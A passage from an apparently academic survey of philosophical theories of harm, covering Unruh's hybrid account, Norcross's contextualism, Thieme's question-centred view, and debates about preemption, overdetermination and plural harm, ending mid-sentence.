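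Shiffrin's motive is partly political, since she finds it troubling that redistributing undeserved wealth should count as harming the rich merely because they end up with less. Rabenberg accepts that redistribution harms them but says the harm may be justified. Shiffrin allows, however, that a severe loss can be a harm if it leaves people in circumstances foreign to them, given their expectations and their idea of themselves. This helps her explain the harm to the genius, although Rabenberg stipulates that the injury also reduces the genius's ambitions. It might also explain the harm to the lottery winner if she had built her plans around the missing million, but not if she never notices the loss.

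Unruh argues that denying harm in such cases creates a further problem. People who lose well-being usually have a claim to compensation, while people who merely miss out on a benefit usually don't. Harm would explain this difference. The lottery winner's claim may not need that explanation, because the money was hers and she can demand it back whether or not losing it harmed her. The genius is the better example for Unruh's purpose, since nobody can give him back his intelligence.

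### How bad a harm is

On a purely non-comparative account, the natural measure of a harm is how bad the resulting state is. Suppose one accident lowers a person's well-being from 100 to −1, and another lowers someone else's from 1 to −1. Both people end up in the same state, so they are harmed equally by this measure, although the first lost 101 units of well-being and the second lost only 2.

Harman avoids this result by counting two things against an act that injures someone who exists anyway: it causes the bad state, and it deprives the person of a life without that state. She therefore thinks it worse to deafen a child than to conceive one who will be deaf. But the second consideration compares the person's life with how it would otherwise have gone. Shiffrin suggests that the seriousness of an obstacle may depend on its source, its strength and how much the obstructed activity matters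 to the person, while de Villiers-Botha can appeal to how strongly someone disvalues what has happened. Neither provides a unit of measurement. This doesn't refute their accounts, since we often rank injuries without one, but they can say less about the size of a harm than defenders of the counterfactual comparative account can.

### Combining two accounts

The non-comparative account has trouble with losses from a high level. The temporal account copes easily with those, but it can't explain why someone born with a painful condition suffers harm, because she has never been better off. Unruh combines the two. If *W* is a person's welfare, *T* a fixed threshold and *C* a comparative baseline, the general formula is:

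a person suffers harm if and only if *W* < *T* or *W* < *C*

In Unruh's version, *T* is the neutral level, at which life is neither good nor bad for the person, and *C* is how well off she was before. More exactly, she suffers harm if she has any ill-being (things that make her life go badly) or if her well-being has fallen. A baby born in pain meets the first condition. The lottery winner meets the second after the theft, and so does a professor who takes a drug that slightly lowers her very high IQ.

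Unruh's case for the account relies on separating harm from harming. Suppose Anne breaks her nose because of something Bert does, and compare a case where she breaks it in the same way but it would have broken whatever anyone did. Bert's responsibility may differ between the two cases, but Anne's injury is the same, so Unruh concludes that whether someone suffers harm can't depend on what would otherwise have happened. Without the separation, the temporal half of the account would also imply that a doctor who can only slow a patient's decline harms him.

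Unruh applies the account to a man, Bob, whom Ann prevents from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before, so he suffers no harm, and Ann can't have harmed him. Unruh allows that what she did may still be objectionable, because she actively prevented a benefit. On this account, a thief who takes a small part of a lottery winner's money harms the winner, but Ann does not harm Bob, even though she keeps him from getting the whole prize. Unruh notes that some views of welfare soften this result, because they count owning a winning ticket as a benefit even before the draw. On those views, taking the ticket from Bob after he had bought it would harm him.

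One state can also be both a harm and a benefit. If a potion reduces Cinderella's toothache but doesn't end it, she suffers harm because her tooth still hurts and benefits because it hurts less than before. Unruh refuses to add such harms and benefits together. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. If we subtract the 5 that Ann still has from the 10 she has lost, her overall harm is 5, the same as Bob's, which is absurd. Losses can be measured on their own, and Unruh thinks the measure should at least reflect their duration. A fall from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years might count as 50 × 10 = 500, though she calls this calculation too simple.

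According to Unruh, the two conditions are united because in both the person's actual welfare is adversely affected. In *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a critical study of the hybrid account in Japanese, Honma (本間, 2026) objects that this phrase is too vague to unite anything, since someone could define harm as having a welfare level below −100 or losing half one's well-being, and describe both as adverse effects. Honma also thinks that refusing to add harms and benefits has a serious drawback. If a drug reduces a man's great pleasure to moderate pleasure, the hybrid account does not settle whether he suffers harm overall, and so perhaps does not settle whether it was wrong to give him the drug. Unruh can reply that her account concerns harm in one respect, but anyone deciding whether to give the drug will want to know about overall harm too.

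### Pills and assassins

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm*, raised two objections, one about temporary benefits and one about death. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, answers the first by comparing two pills that a man called Cesar might take. His well-being follows the same course in both cases:

| Case | Start | Next | Afterwards | Afterwards, without the pill |
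|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial pill | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful pill | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Carlson and his co-authors find it implausible that Cesar suffers any harm in the first case. Unruh argues that he does, because his well-being falls from 10 to 1 and that is bad for him. In her view, the cases differ because the harmful pill causes the fall, while the beneficial pill's effect wears off. In the same way, a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that returns a few hours later. She adds that when Cesar decides whether to take the beneficial pill, he should compare his final level of 1 with the 0 he started from, not with the temporary 10.

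Honma replies that Carlson and his co-authors meant the pill to be responsible for everything that follows, including the final level of 1, and that such a pill is easy to describe. Choosing the starting level as the baseline doesn't help in general either. Suppose Cesar takes the harmful pill at the start, before his well-being rises to 10 for some other reason, and the pill later brings it down to 1. He ends up 1 higher than he started, but the pill has lowered his well-being by 9.

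Unruh offers three possible replies to the problem of death. The first is to concede that death is strictly a prevented benefit, and to explain that we call it a harm because killing is usually a grave wrong. Honma points out that a young person who dies of an illness suffers no wrong, but her death still seems to be a harm. The second reply, which draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that a person's prospects are part of how well off she is now, so a victim becomes worse off when she loses the prospect of continued life. Honma responds with a case in which the assassin unknowingly gives the sleeping man a harmless substitute for the lethal drug. When the assassin gives the drug, the man is sleeping healthily whether or not it is lethal, and it is hard to believe that his well-being at that moment differs between the two cases. The third reply is to borrow Harman's list and count death as bad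 in itself. A hedonist, who thinks that only pain is bad in itself, could not accept this, so Unruh's account would no longer be neutral between theories of well-being.

The hybrid account therefore deals with the stolen winnings much better than with the assassin. Carlson and his co-authors suspect that the trouble lies in starting from harmed states. They say nobody would try to understand kicking by starting with a theory of the state of being kicked. Unruh answers that she wants to study harm and harming separately, and that the link between them is modest. In her view, nobody can harm a person who suffers no harm, just as nobody can blind a person who isn't blind afterwards. Painless killing could be a counterexample even to this. If the assassin harms his victim without ever putting him in a harmed state, then a person can be harmed without suffering a harm in Unruh's sense.

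## Views that give up a fixed comparison

Each account so far applies one test to every event, and each test seems to fail in some cases. One response is to improve the test, as Unruh does by combining two of them. Alastair Norcross instead gives up the idea that one comparison, chosen in advance, decides every case. He still uses the comparisons but denies that any one of them has special status in determining whether an act is harmful.

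### Harm and the conversation

Norcross is a consequentialist, so he judges acts by their results, which usually differ by degree. Someone can give slightly more or less to charity, and no amount marks the point where giving becomes right. In his book *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross concludes that morality ranks a person's options from better to worse without dividing them into right and wrong. He treats harm the same way, as he had in *Harming In Context* (2005). On his view, the basic facts are comparisons of the form "this act is worse for her than that one" rather than facts of the form "this act harms her".

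*Some Acts Really Harm* reconstructs his argument, which begins with the question of what "if the agent had not acted" means in the counterfactual comparative account. It could mean that the agent stayed still, that she wasn't there at all, or that she did whatever she does in the nearest possible world without the act.

Norcross tests the first two readings with an example. A scientist is about to torture a man when a woman walks in, and the scientist offers her control of a hundred buttons. If she presses nothing, the man will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 will make the agony slightly milder, button 98 slightly milder still, and so on down to button 0, which will spare him completely. She presses 99. If she had stayed still or been somewhere else, the man would have suffered slightly more, so both readings imply that she benefited him. Norcross thinks she clearly harmed him.

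The nearest-world reading fails because it makes harm depend on the agent's character. The more vicious a man is, the more likely it is that he would otherwise have done something worse, in which case his attack counts as a benefit. For example, a coach benefits someone by choking him if he would otherwise have assaulted him more violently. The reading also counts a generous woman's gift as a harm whenever she would otherwise have given more.

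Norcross proposes that an act harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the agent taken "the appropriate alternative". Like "here", this phrase refers to different things depending on the conversation. Suppose Norcross's father writes a will that leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. People discussing his plans for the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing his conduct can truly say that it benefited him, because they are comparing half with nothing.

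Eggleston agrees that the nearest-world reading fails, but he defends the other two, and with them the idea that some acts plainly harm. He accepts that pressing button 99 benefited the man, even though button 0 would have helped him far more, because causing pain can benefit someone who would otherwise suffer more. We can still call the woman a monster. In Eggleston's reversed example, Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that reduces it slightly. She has surely harmed him, although she leaves him with great pleasure and could have left him with none. If Norcross's reasons for saying that button 99 harmed the man were good, parallel reasons would show that Angela benefited Vincent.

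The reversed case is a stronger objection to those reasons than to contextualism itself. Anyone discussing Angela would naturally compare what she did with leaving Vincent alone, and on that comparison contextualism also implies that she harmed him.

Eggleston also adds eleven buttons to the original board, ten of which would make the agony worse than if the woman did nothing. If the extra buttons changed the comparison speakers had in mind, pressing 99 could turn from a harm into a benefit, and he thinks verdicts about harm should be more stable than that. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that in almost any conversation speakers would still compare pressing 99 with pressing 0, because 0 is just as easy to press and hardly anyone accepts suffering that is so easy to prevent.

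He then adds to the original case a bystander who would have pressed button 0 but wanders off when he sees the woman at the controls. If she had been there and stayed still, the man would have suffered the full agony. If she had never been there, he wouldn't have suffered at all. Pressing 99 therefore benefits him on one of the readings Eggleston defends and harms him on the other. Eggleston declines to choose between them, and this seems to be the weakest point in his position, because a plain fact about harming needs a definite baseline.

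Eggleston and Norcross also disagree about whether contextualism is right about the word "harm". Contextualism allows someone to say that she called an act a harming yesterday, that her claim was true, and that the act was not a harming. Eggleston finds this absurd. He argues that every competent speaker knows that "here" changes its reference from place to place, but nobody seems to know anything similar about "harm". Norcross answers that many people once took "polite" and "sacrilegious" to have a single universal standard, and that most of them have since learned otherwise. He adds that philosophers disagree so widely about harm that any account, including Eggleston's, implies that many people misunderstand the word.

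Johansson and Risberg offer a different linguistic test. A man who is 190 centimetres tall may count as tall among his colleagues but not among basketball players, whereas we can truly say that a mosquito bite is harmful even in a conversation about deaths. But this example doesn't seem to count against Norcross's view, because talking about deaths makes the bite seem minor without making death the alternative to being bitten.

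### The question a choice raises

If the relevant alternatives depended on the agent's situation and not on who was discussing it, we could give up the single fixed comparison and still have plain facts about harm. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* tries to show how. In Thieme's example, Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs, without knowing what any of them does. The red drug would cure her. The first blue drug would relieve some of her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living. The second blue drug would do nothing, leaving her even worse off. She likes blue, so she takes the first blue drug, and would otherwise have taken the second.

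The counterfactual comparative account implies that taking the first blue drug benefited her, but also that taking a blue drug harmed her, because if she hadn't taken a blue drug she would have taken the red one. Yet she did both by swallowing one pill. Thieme argues that this conflict arises because the account compares every act, however we describe it, with its absence. On Thieme's view, only some ways of dividing up a person's options are relevant to whether she is harmed, and we find them by asking what practical question the choice raises.

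In linguistics, a question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each answer. "How well does Arya's life go?" produces a separate group for every level of lifetime well-being. Thieme uses this fine-grained question to decide which act is *most* harmful or beneficial. Whether an act is harmful at all depends on a coarser question, which is whether her life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. The method has four steps:

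1. List the lives the person could have, given the agent's options.
2. Group each life with the best or the worst, depending on which it resembles more in how she fares. Lifetime well-being matters most, but particular pleasures and pains count too, and so does whether her life is improving or declining.
3. Find the pair of acts that divides the options in the same way.
4. Compare those two acts as the counterfactual comparative account would. Any more specific way of performing one of them gets the same verdict.

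Suppose Arya's life would be worth 80 with the red drug, −10 with the first blue drug and −30 with the second. Since −10 is 90 away from 80 but 20 away from −30, the two blue drugs belong in one group. The relevant acts are therefore taking the red drug and taking a blue one. Taking a blue drug harms her, and so does taking the first blue drug, because it is a way of taking a blue drug. The act of taking either the red drug or the first blue one includes an option from each group, so it neither harms nor benefits her overall.

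Thieme wants verdicts about harm to fit with good advice, so that a person has sufficient self-interested reason to do what would benefit her and not to do what would harm her. Thieme's account gives the right answer in Carlson's game of darts. Hitting board 1 benefits you because $1,000 is near the top of what you could win, and hitting board 2 harms you because $100 is near the bottom.

"Close enough to the best" is vague, as Thieme admits. Suppose Arya takes a drug that makes her life barely worth living. She could have had a full cure instead, and two other drugs would have left her life not worth living. Thieme thinks the drug she takes benefits her but allows that someone with stricter standards could reasonably say that it harms her.

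Another of Thieme's cases raises a more serious difficulty. Claire runs a successful hedge fund. If she keeps her investments, her life will continue to go very well. If she buys company X, she will take a slight loss, and if she buys Y or Z, she will be ruined and her life won't be worth living. She buys X. Her life is still much closer to the best available than to the worst, so Thieme concludes that buying X benefited her, even though it left her worse off than she was before and than she would have been had she done nothing. If Y and Z are removed, buying X becomes the worst option, and since the method always separates the worst life from the best, buying X now harms her. Whether buying X harms or benefits Claire therefore depends on whether she also had two ruinous options that she didn't take. Eggleston feared this kind of instability when he added buttons to Norcross's board, and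 here it arises without any change of conversation.

The account also applies so far only to the acts of a single agent. Thieme expects to extend it to other events, but an illness does not choose among options, so the account would need another way to identify the relevant alternatives.

### Adverse effects without a theory of them

Johansson and Risberg hold that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. Instead of looking for a better way to select alternatives, they argue that we already understand adverse effects well enough from other subjects. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if, without the crash, some other event would have done at least as much damage. Conversely, an expert's belief that the economy is in bad shape doesn't adversely affect the economy, even if the economy would have been fine had she not believed this. If we can make these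 judgments without a counterfactual test, perhaps we can also judge without one that the Joker harms Batman by spraying tear gas in one of his eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both.

An obvious objection is that this analysis is circular, since "adversely affects her well-being" may just mean "harms her". Johansson and Risberg reply that if the two phrases mean the same, that counts in favour of the analysis. They also deny that "adversely affects" by itself means "harms", since a bad revision can adversely affect a poem even though poems can't be harmed.

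A related complaint is that the account is empty because everyone already accepts it. On this complaint, defending the account is like making a complicated speech in favour of a motion that has already passed, an example from Thomas Nagel. The reply is that the account can't be trivial if it conflicts with the leading theories. For instance, it implies that the counterfactual comparative account is false, because that account gives the wrong result about the tear gas.

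This only partly answers the charge of emptiness. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs, which would make Robin better off, but keeps them. Philosophers disagree about whether he harms Robin. Johansson and Risberg say it is just as unclear whether he adversely affects Robin's well-being, and they count it as a virtue of their account that it explains the disagreement. But the account doesn't settle whether Batman harms Robin. We will probably reach the same verdict about adverse effects as about harm, so hardly any example could count against the account. Johansson and Risberg concede that it is less informative than its rivals and suggest that we may have to lower our expectations.

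### Doing without harm

In "Doing Away with Harm", Bradley concludes from the failure of the rival theories that the notion of harm is itself at fault. As Johansson and Risberg report his argument, every existing account faces serious problems. The counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs, which Bradley thinks he doesn't, and accounts that require an intrinsically bad state struggle to explain how painless killing harms its victim. Bradley also thinks that moral disapproval distorts our judgments about harm, which helps to explain why a satisfactory theory has been so hard to find. He calls the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and says we should abandon it, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once believed burning things gave off.

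Bradley accepts that we have reasons to avoid the things we call harms, but he thinks we should state those reasons in other terms. Many of them could be stated in terms of levels of well-being. In the sick child example, we can say how much the partial dose helped her and how much more the full dose would have helped. Someone who knows this and still wonders whether the pharmacist's mistake "harmed" her doesn't seem to be missing any fact about how she fared. Mill's principle is harder to restate, because lawmakers would have to say which kinds of setback justify coercion. But they have to decide that anyway, and the word "harm" makes that decision easy to overlook.

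Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing theories doesn't show that the notion is a jumble. Some of those theories fail because they count too many things as harms, and treating harm as a collection of several notions would add more. If moral disapproval distorts some of our judgments, a theorist can discount the judgments that conflict with her theory. They also believe their own account is unified. People commit murder in many ways, such as by poisoning someone or locking them up without water, but murder is still one thing. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) also rejects the case for abandoning the notion, including the claims that it is defective and that harm is morally insignificant.

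The comparison with murder is of limited help. All murders have roughly this in common, that someone intentionally and wrongly kills a person, but Johansson and Risberg can't name a similar common feature of adverse effects. They suspect that an event adversely affects someone sometimes because of what it causes, sometimes because of what would otherwise have happened, and sometimes because it is part of something bad for her. Bradley could answer that "adverse effect" is just a new name for the same jumble. His own inference is also open to doubt, since a notion can be hard to define and still be useful.

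### What remains of "do not harm"

Suppose the woman at the buttons wants to follow a rule that only forbids harming. On Eggleston's view, none of her options in the original case is harmful, so the rule allows her to press 99 or do nothing. If she ought to press 0, some other principle, such as a duty to relieve suffering, has to explain why.

Norcross accepts that, on his view, the rule requires the woman to press 0 in almost any conversation, but only because the speakers already think she should. He thinks that once we have ranked her options and know what she would have to sacrifice for each, saying that one of them harms the man adds nothing, and so harm has no basic role in morality. Johansson and Risberg doubt that people could even apply a rule whose content shifts between conversations, since the woman either presses a button or doesn't, and can't press it relative to one conversation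 but not another. The rule's writer could avoid this problem by stating the comparison in it, but the rule would then include more than "do not harm".

On Thieme's account, if the buttons reduce the man's suffering in equal steps and nothing else about his life matters, the line between benefit and harm falls about halfway along the board, so pressing 40 benefits him and pressing 60 harms him. The rule against harm then forbids leaving someone closer to the worst life you could give her than to the best. This is very demanding. If you could improve a stranger's life by giving her money and you give her nothing, you leave her with the worst life available and so harm her overall. If you can help only one of two strangers, you harm one of them whatever you do. The rule could therefore at most give a reason that other reasons often outweigh. This difficulty doesn't arise when a person is considering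 only her own interests, which is the case Thieme's argument about reasons addresses.

Johansson and Risberg can keep the rule unchanged. It is as clear as our judgments about adverse effects, so it plainly covers a stabbing but gives Batman no guidance about the golf clubs. They treat how much weight the rule should have as a question for moral theory.

Someone persuaded by Bradley would replace the rule with more specific ones. A hospital might tell its staff not to leave a patient worse off than she would be without treatment, and not to give her less medicine than her doctor prescribed. The pharmacist who supplied the partial dose followed the first rule and broke the second.

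## When the same loss would have happened anyway

The pharmacist's mistake left the child worse off because she would otherwise have had the full dose. But sometimes a person who avoided one loss would have suffered another that was just as bad or worse, and comparing the two can make the first look harmless. In cases of preemption, one event causes a loss and thereby prevents another event from causing a similar or greater one. In cases of overdetermination, several events occur that are each enough to cause the same loss. Accounts of harm that agree on most ordinary injuries differ on these cases.

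### Three losses and a gift

In Norcross's example, a coach loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. The coach has been learning to manage his anger, and this is restraint for him, because he would otherwise have dismembered Phil.

Suppose Phil's life will be worth 100 if the coach leaves him alone, 90 if the coach chokes him and 20 if the coach dismembers him. The counterfactual comparative account compares Phil's life after the choking with his life in the nearest world without it. The coach is just as angry in that world, so he dismembers Phil, whose life is then worth 20. The harm is 20 − 90 = −70, so on this account the choking benefited Phil by 70. The world where Phil goes home unhurt is further away, so it isn't used in the calculation.

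In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack an instant before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. If neither had threatened him, he would have lived for decades. But without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, and without the cannonball he would still have died of the heart attack. On this account, neither event harmed him, apart from any difference in pain and the instant of life, at most, that he lost to the heart attack, even though he has lost decades.

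A third case goes back to Derek Parfit. Two gunmen, acting independently, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If we remove one shot, the other still kills him, so each shot counts as zero harm. Here we can't even say that one shot killed him before the other could.

The same structure appears in ordinary cases. In *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Petersson (2018) imagines a journal that rejects a manuscript if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection. Both recommend rejecting his manuscript. Neither report made a difference to the outcome, so neither reviewer harmed him.

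The same difficulty arises for benefits. Johansson and Risberg suppose that Batman has bought two sets of golf clubs, one superb and one slightly less good. He gives Robin the slightly less good set, which makes Robin much better off. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the superb set. The account implies that this generous present harmed Robin. With some made-up levels of well-being, the four results are:

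| Event | Actual level | Level without the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach chokes Phil | 90 | 20 | Benefit of 70 |
| Batman's heart attack | 40 | 40 | Neither harm nor benefit |
| One of the two fatal shots | 40 | 40 | Neither harm nor benefit |
| Batman gives Robin the lesser clubs | 60 | 65 | Harm of 5 |

Most people would reject all four.

### Harm in one respect

Klocksiem defends the account's verdict on the heart attack, and Hanna largely agrees with him. They think the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but not overall. If it hurt, the pain was a harm, but the heart attack didn't take away decades he would otherwise have had. Suppose Batman knew that either the heart attack or the cannonball was about to kill him. He would have reason to care which would hurt more, but little other reason to care which killed him. Bradley concedes that this supports the defence.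 If the cannonball would have been the more painful death, the heart attack may have benefited Batman overall.

Jeff McMahan takes a similar view of a case in which an attacker kills a man whom hired killers would otherwise have killed. To say that the attacker seriously harmed him, we have to compare his death with a life in which neither the attacker nor the hired killers kill him. But suppose a bus would have hit him a week later. To keep the verdict, we must also imagine that the bus doesn't hit him, and it's hard to see where to stop removing threats. This seems to me the best argument for accepting what the account implies about the heart attack. It also suggests that part of what strikes us as terrible about such a death is the victim's whole situation, not the event that killed him.

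The defence still needs each event to be harmful in some respect, which is difficult to show in the case of the gunmen. Hanna starts from Bradley's list, on which an event harms someone in one respect if it is bad for her in itself, brings about something bad for her, or prevents something good for her. If the two bullets kill the man instantly and painlessly, neither shot meets any of these conditions. Neither prevents him from living longer, because the other would have killed him anyway. Counting damage to the body as bad in itself would make each shot harmful, but it would also build a theory of well-being into the account of harm. (De Villiers-Botha, discussing Hanna's defence in a 2018 paper on the omission and pre-emption problems, argues that the account was never neutral about well-being.) Hanna instead adds a fourth condition, that the event belongs to a group of events that together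 meet one of the other three. Each shot then harms the man in one respect because the two shots together deprive him of his future.

Even with this addition, the account implies that a hired killer who shoots a man a second before a rival would have done so does not harm him overall. Hanna accepts this result, and can still condemn the killer for wronging his victim. But a rule that forbids only overall harm would not apply to the killer, and people who want the principle of nonmaleficence to cover murder will probably find that unacceptable.

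### What the coach could have done instead

Hanna does give up the standard account for the coach, but only if the coach would have dismembered Phil freely. In that case the coach could also have left Phil alone, and Phil has good reason to wish that he had. If the coach has so little control that choking Phil is his only way of not dismembering him, Hanna thinks the choking benefits Phil. He compares this to a man who feels himself turning into the Hulk and roughly locks the person who angered him in a basement to avoid smashing him.

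Hanna therefore changes the baseline for free acts. A free act harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed any act *of that type*. The result then depends heavily on how we sort acts into types. Hanna first considers sorting them by any intention the agent acts on. The choking then counts as an attempt to hurt Phil, without which he would be at 100, and also as an act of self-restraint, without which he would be at 20, so it would both harm and benefit him overall.

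To avoid this contradiction, Hanna uses only the agent's fundamental intentions. The coach's intention to hurt Phil is fundamental because it explains why he chokes him, why he would otherwise have dismembered him, and why he holds back only so far. The choking is therefore an attempt to hurt Phil, the baseline is 100, and the harm is 10. (Comparing the choking with the coach's doing nothing to Phil gives the same number.)

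Suppose the coach wants to steal Phil's life savings and knows he'll refrain only if he first kicks Phil and feels sorry for him. He kicks Phil to keep himself from stealing. The kick and the theft seem to have different fundamental intentions, so the baseline for the kick would be a world where Phil loses his savings, and the kick would benefit him. Hanna offers two readings. If the coach can't control what he will do later, the kick is a benefit. If he is just unwilling to spare Phil both, his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil or kick him, and the kick is a harm. The second reading gives the right verdict, but a theorist who can redescribe an intention as "steal or kick" has a lot of freedom to reach whatever verdict he wants.

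Hanna's revision has two other limits. It treats free acts differently from other events, so a rockslide still counts as benefiting Phil if it injures him just before a worse one would have. Bradley thinks an account of harm should treat the two alike. The revision also doesn't change the verdict about the gunmen, since the victim would still have died if either gunman had not tried to hurt anybody.

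*Actualism and Joint Harm* (Thieme 2025) argues that the leading accounts of harm have a more general fault, which is that they are actualist. In ethics, actualists judge an act while holding fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do, and possibilists do not. Thieme argues that a possibilist account would avoid several of the objections to the leading accounts. A possibilist can compare the choking with leaving Phil alone, since the coach could have done that even though he wouldn't have. The possibilist therefore reaches Hanna's verdict without deciding which of the coach's intentions is fundamental.

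### Events that harm together

Parfit suggested that the gunmen harm their victim together, although neither harms him alone. Feit turned this suggestion into a theory of plural harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state the basic idea as two conditions. A group of events harms a person if and only if:

1. she would have been better off if none of the events in the group had occurred, and
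2. no smaller group drawn from it meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes irrelevant events from the group. Without it, the two shots and the song of a nearby blackbird would together harm the man, because he would have been better off if none of the three had happened. The conditions imply that the two shots together harm the man, and that the heart attack and the cannonball together harm Batman. When a group contains only one event, the conditions reduce to the counterfactual comparative account, so defenders of that account can keep it and add to it.

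This does not help with Phil's case. The dismemberment never happened, so there is no second event to group with the choking, and Feit's theory implies that the choking benefited Phil overall.

Petersson argues that the theory also fails in the case of the two gunmen, on its own terms. By stipulation, if either gunman had not fired, the other still would have. So if they had not both fired, one of them would have, and the man would still be dead. The pair of shots therefore makes no more difference to him than either shot does. Feit gets a different answer because he asks what would have happened if *neither* had fired, a possibility more distant from what actually happened. Petersson suspects that the theory appeals to us because we picture accomplices, each of whom would have stayed at home without the other.

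Feit can reply that "the two shots" refers to the shots themselves, not to one large event, so the natural comparison is with a case in which neither was fired. That answers the charge of confusion, but not Petersson's deeper complaint that Feit has given up the idea that made the account attractive, which is that harm leaves someone worse off than in the nearest alternative. Petersson would rather keep that idea and say that nothing harmed the man, not even the two shots together. He adds that we can still blame the gunmen, because each was causally involved in the death. Even so, it is hard to accept that two people can shoot a man dead without anything having harmed him.

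Carlson and colleagues raise different objections, the first of which concerns a complication that Feit adds. Suppose three people shoot a man, any two of the shots would have killed him, and one alone would not have injured him. Under the two conditions, each pair of shots is harmful, but the three together are not. Feit thinks the three together harm him as well, so he also counts as harmful any group made up of harmful groups.

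But suppose a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Together they cure the headache and give him heartburn, but either one alone would have cured it without the heartburn. Say his well-being would be −10 with no pill and 0 with one, and is −2 with both. He would have been 2 better off if he had skipped either pill and taken the other, so each pill harmed him by 2. By Feit's addition, the two pills together harmed him. But if we define benefit as the reverse of harm, they also benefited him together, because he would have been 8 worse off with neither pill, and skipping only one would not have left him worse off. The same pills cannot both harm and benefit him overall.

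Feit's more refined version combines only groups that harm to the same degree, but the two pills harm the man equally, so the contradiction returns. Magnus Jedenheim Edling objected to Feit's verdicts on events that depend on each other. His version replaces the second condition with a test of what would have happened if one event in a group had occurred without the others. Carlson and colleagues show that the painkillers produce the same contradiction for this version. Either theorist could avoid the contradiction by denying that benefit is the reverse of harm, but the counterfactual comparative account is as plausible for benefits as for harms, so the denial looks ad hoc.

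Dropping the addition and returning to the two conditions would be simpler, but Carlson and colleagues think that would fail too. Suppose two people inject a man with different substances, each harmless by itself, and the mixture kills him. He would have survived if he had received only one of the injections. Each injection therefore counts as harmful individually, so the pair contains a smaller harmful group and does not count as harming him together. Yet this is about as clear an example as there could be of two events that harm someone together.

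An act can also belong to a harmful group without itself harming anyone. Suppose one gunman kills a man, and a second then fires into the corpse. If the first had not fired, the second still would have, and would have killed him. The conditions put both shots in a harmful group, although the second did not affect the man's well-being. On Jedenheim Edling's version, even warming a frozen corpse from −30 to −29 degrees can belong to a harmful group. So when Feit places each of the original gunmen in such a group, he has not yet said that either of them harmed anybody, and someone who wants to know whether her own shot would harm a person still has no answer.

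### What the event caused

The repairs so far work by removing events and checking what would change. In *What is Harming?*, Gardner divides a theory of harming into a substantive part, about what harming affects in a person's life, and a formal part. Gardner, Bontly and Northcott have developed different versions of the causal-counterfactual account, which changes the formal part by removing a state that the event caused, not the event itself. On the simplest version, as Johansson and Risberg present it, an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be in a state without which she would have fared better.

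This account handles the deaths well. Each shot plausibly causes the man to be dead, and if he were not dead, he would have decades to live. The same goes for the heart attack. The choking causes Phil to be in pain, and if he had not been in pain, the coach would not have been dismembering him. But the verdict on the choking depends on how we describe the state. If the state is having a bruised throat, the nearest world without it may be the one where Phil loses his limbs.

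Robin's golf clubs are a problem, however, because Batman's present still counts as a harm. It causes Robin to be in the state of having the lesser clubs, and if he had not been in that state, he would have had the better ones.

Johansson and Risberg give another case that seems designed to challenge these accounts. Batman is ill, and a hundred admirers line up to cure him, but only one can give him a pill. The first ninety-nine have ordinary pills, which would raise his well-being from, say, 10 to 70. The last person's pill also tastes of strawberries and would raise it to 75. The first person gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second would have; if neither had, the third would have, and so on.

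The first admirer's act causes Batman to be at 70. In the nearest world where he is not at 70, he has the strawberry pill and is at 75, so the account implies that she harmed him. The counterfactual comparative account does only slightly better. It does not imply that the cure harmed him, but it does imply that the first admirer did not benefit him, because the second would have provided the same cure.

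A defender can object to the way we changed the past. Perhaps in the nearest world where Batman is not at 70, the first admirer still gives him her pill and it doesn't work. He is then at 10, so the cure was not a harm. Johansson and Risberg think Bontly would say this, but they point out that Gardner's arguments require the opposite policy, on which an effect's cause would not have occurred if the effect had not. They also doubt that a strict ban on changing the past can deal with every counterexample.

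Contrastive accounts add a second comparison. In Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, the claim that an event harmed someone is incomplete until we say what we are contrasting it with. If *c* is the event, *e* its effect, and *c\** and *e\** the contrasts, a person is harmed just in case:

1. *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**, and
2. *e* leaves her worse off than *e\** would have done.

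Northcott borrows an example from work on causation. It sounds wrong to say that sipping hemlock rather than gulping it harmed Socrates, but right to say that sipping hemlock rather than wine did. Likewise, choking Phil rather than leaving him alone harmed him, but choking him rather than dismembering him did not. Both claims are true, and people disagree about the coach because they leave out the contrast. The drawback, as with Norcross's contextualism, is that no verdict about harm holds for every contrast.

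In the queue case, suppose the contrast is that the first admirer does nothing. The second would then step forward, so Batman is at 70 either way, and the first admirer neither harms nor benefits him. If the contrast is instead that nobody gives him a pill, she benefits him by 60. These answers are better than those of the simple causal-counterfactual account, provided we are allowed the second contrast.

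Johansson and Risberg object that badly chosen contrasts still produce absurd results. Suppose the superb set has two clubs and the lesser set only one. If Batman gives Robin the lesser set rather than nothing, he causes Robin to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. If the nearest world where Robin owns an even number is the one where he gets the superb set, then on Northcott's account, giving him the lesser set rather than nothing harms him. Northcott can probably reply that the effect should be one level of well-being rather than another, and owning an odd number of clubs is not a level of well-being.

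The gunmen are harder for him. If the contrast to one man's firing is that he doesn't fire, the victim is dead in both cases. Northcott does not claim to have solved this. Instead he questions how much our judgements about preemption are worth, using three cases that he says share a structure:

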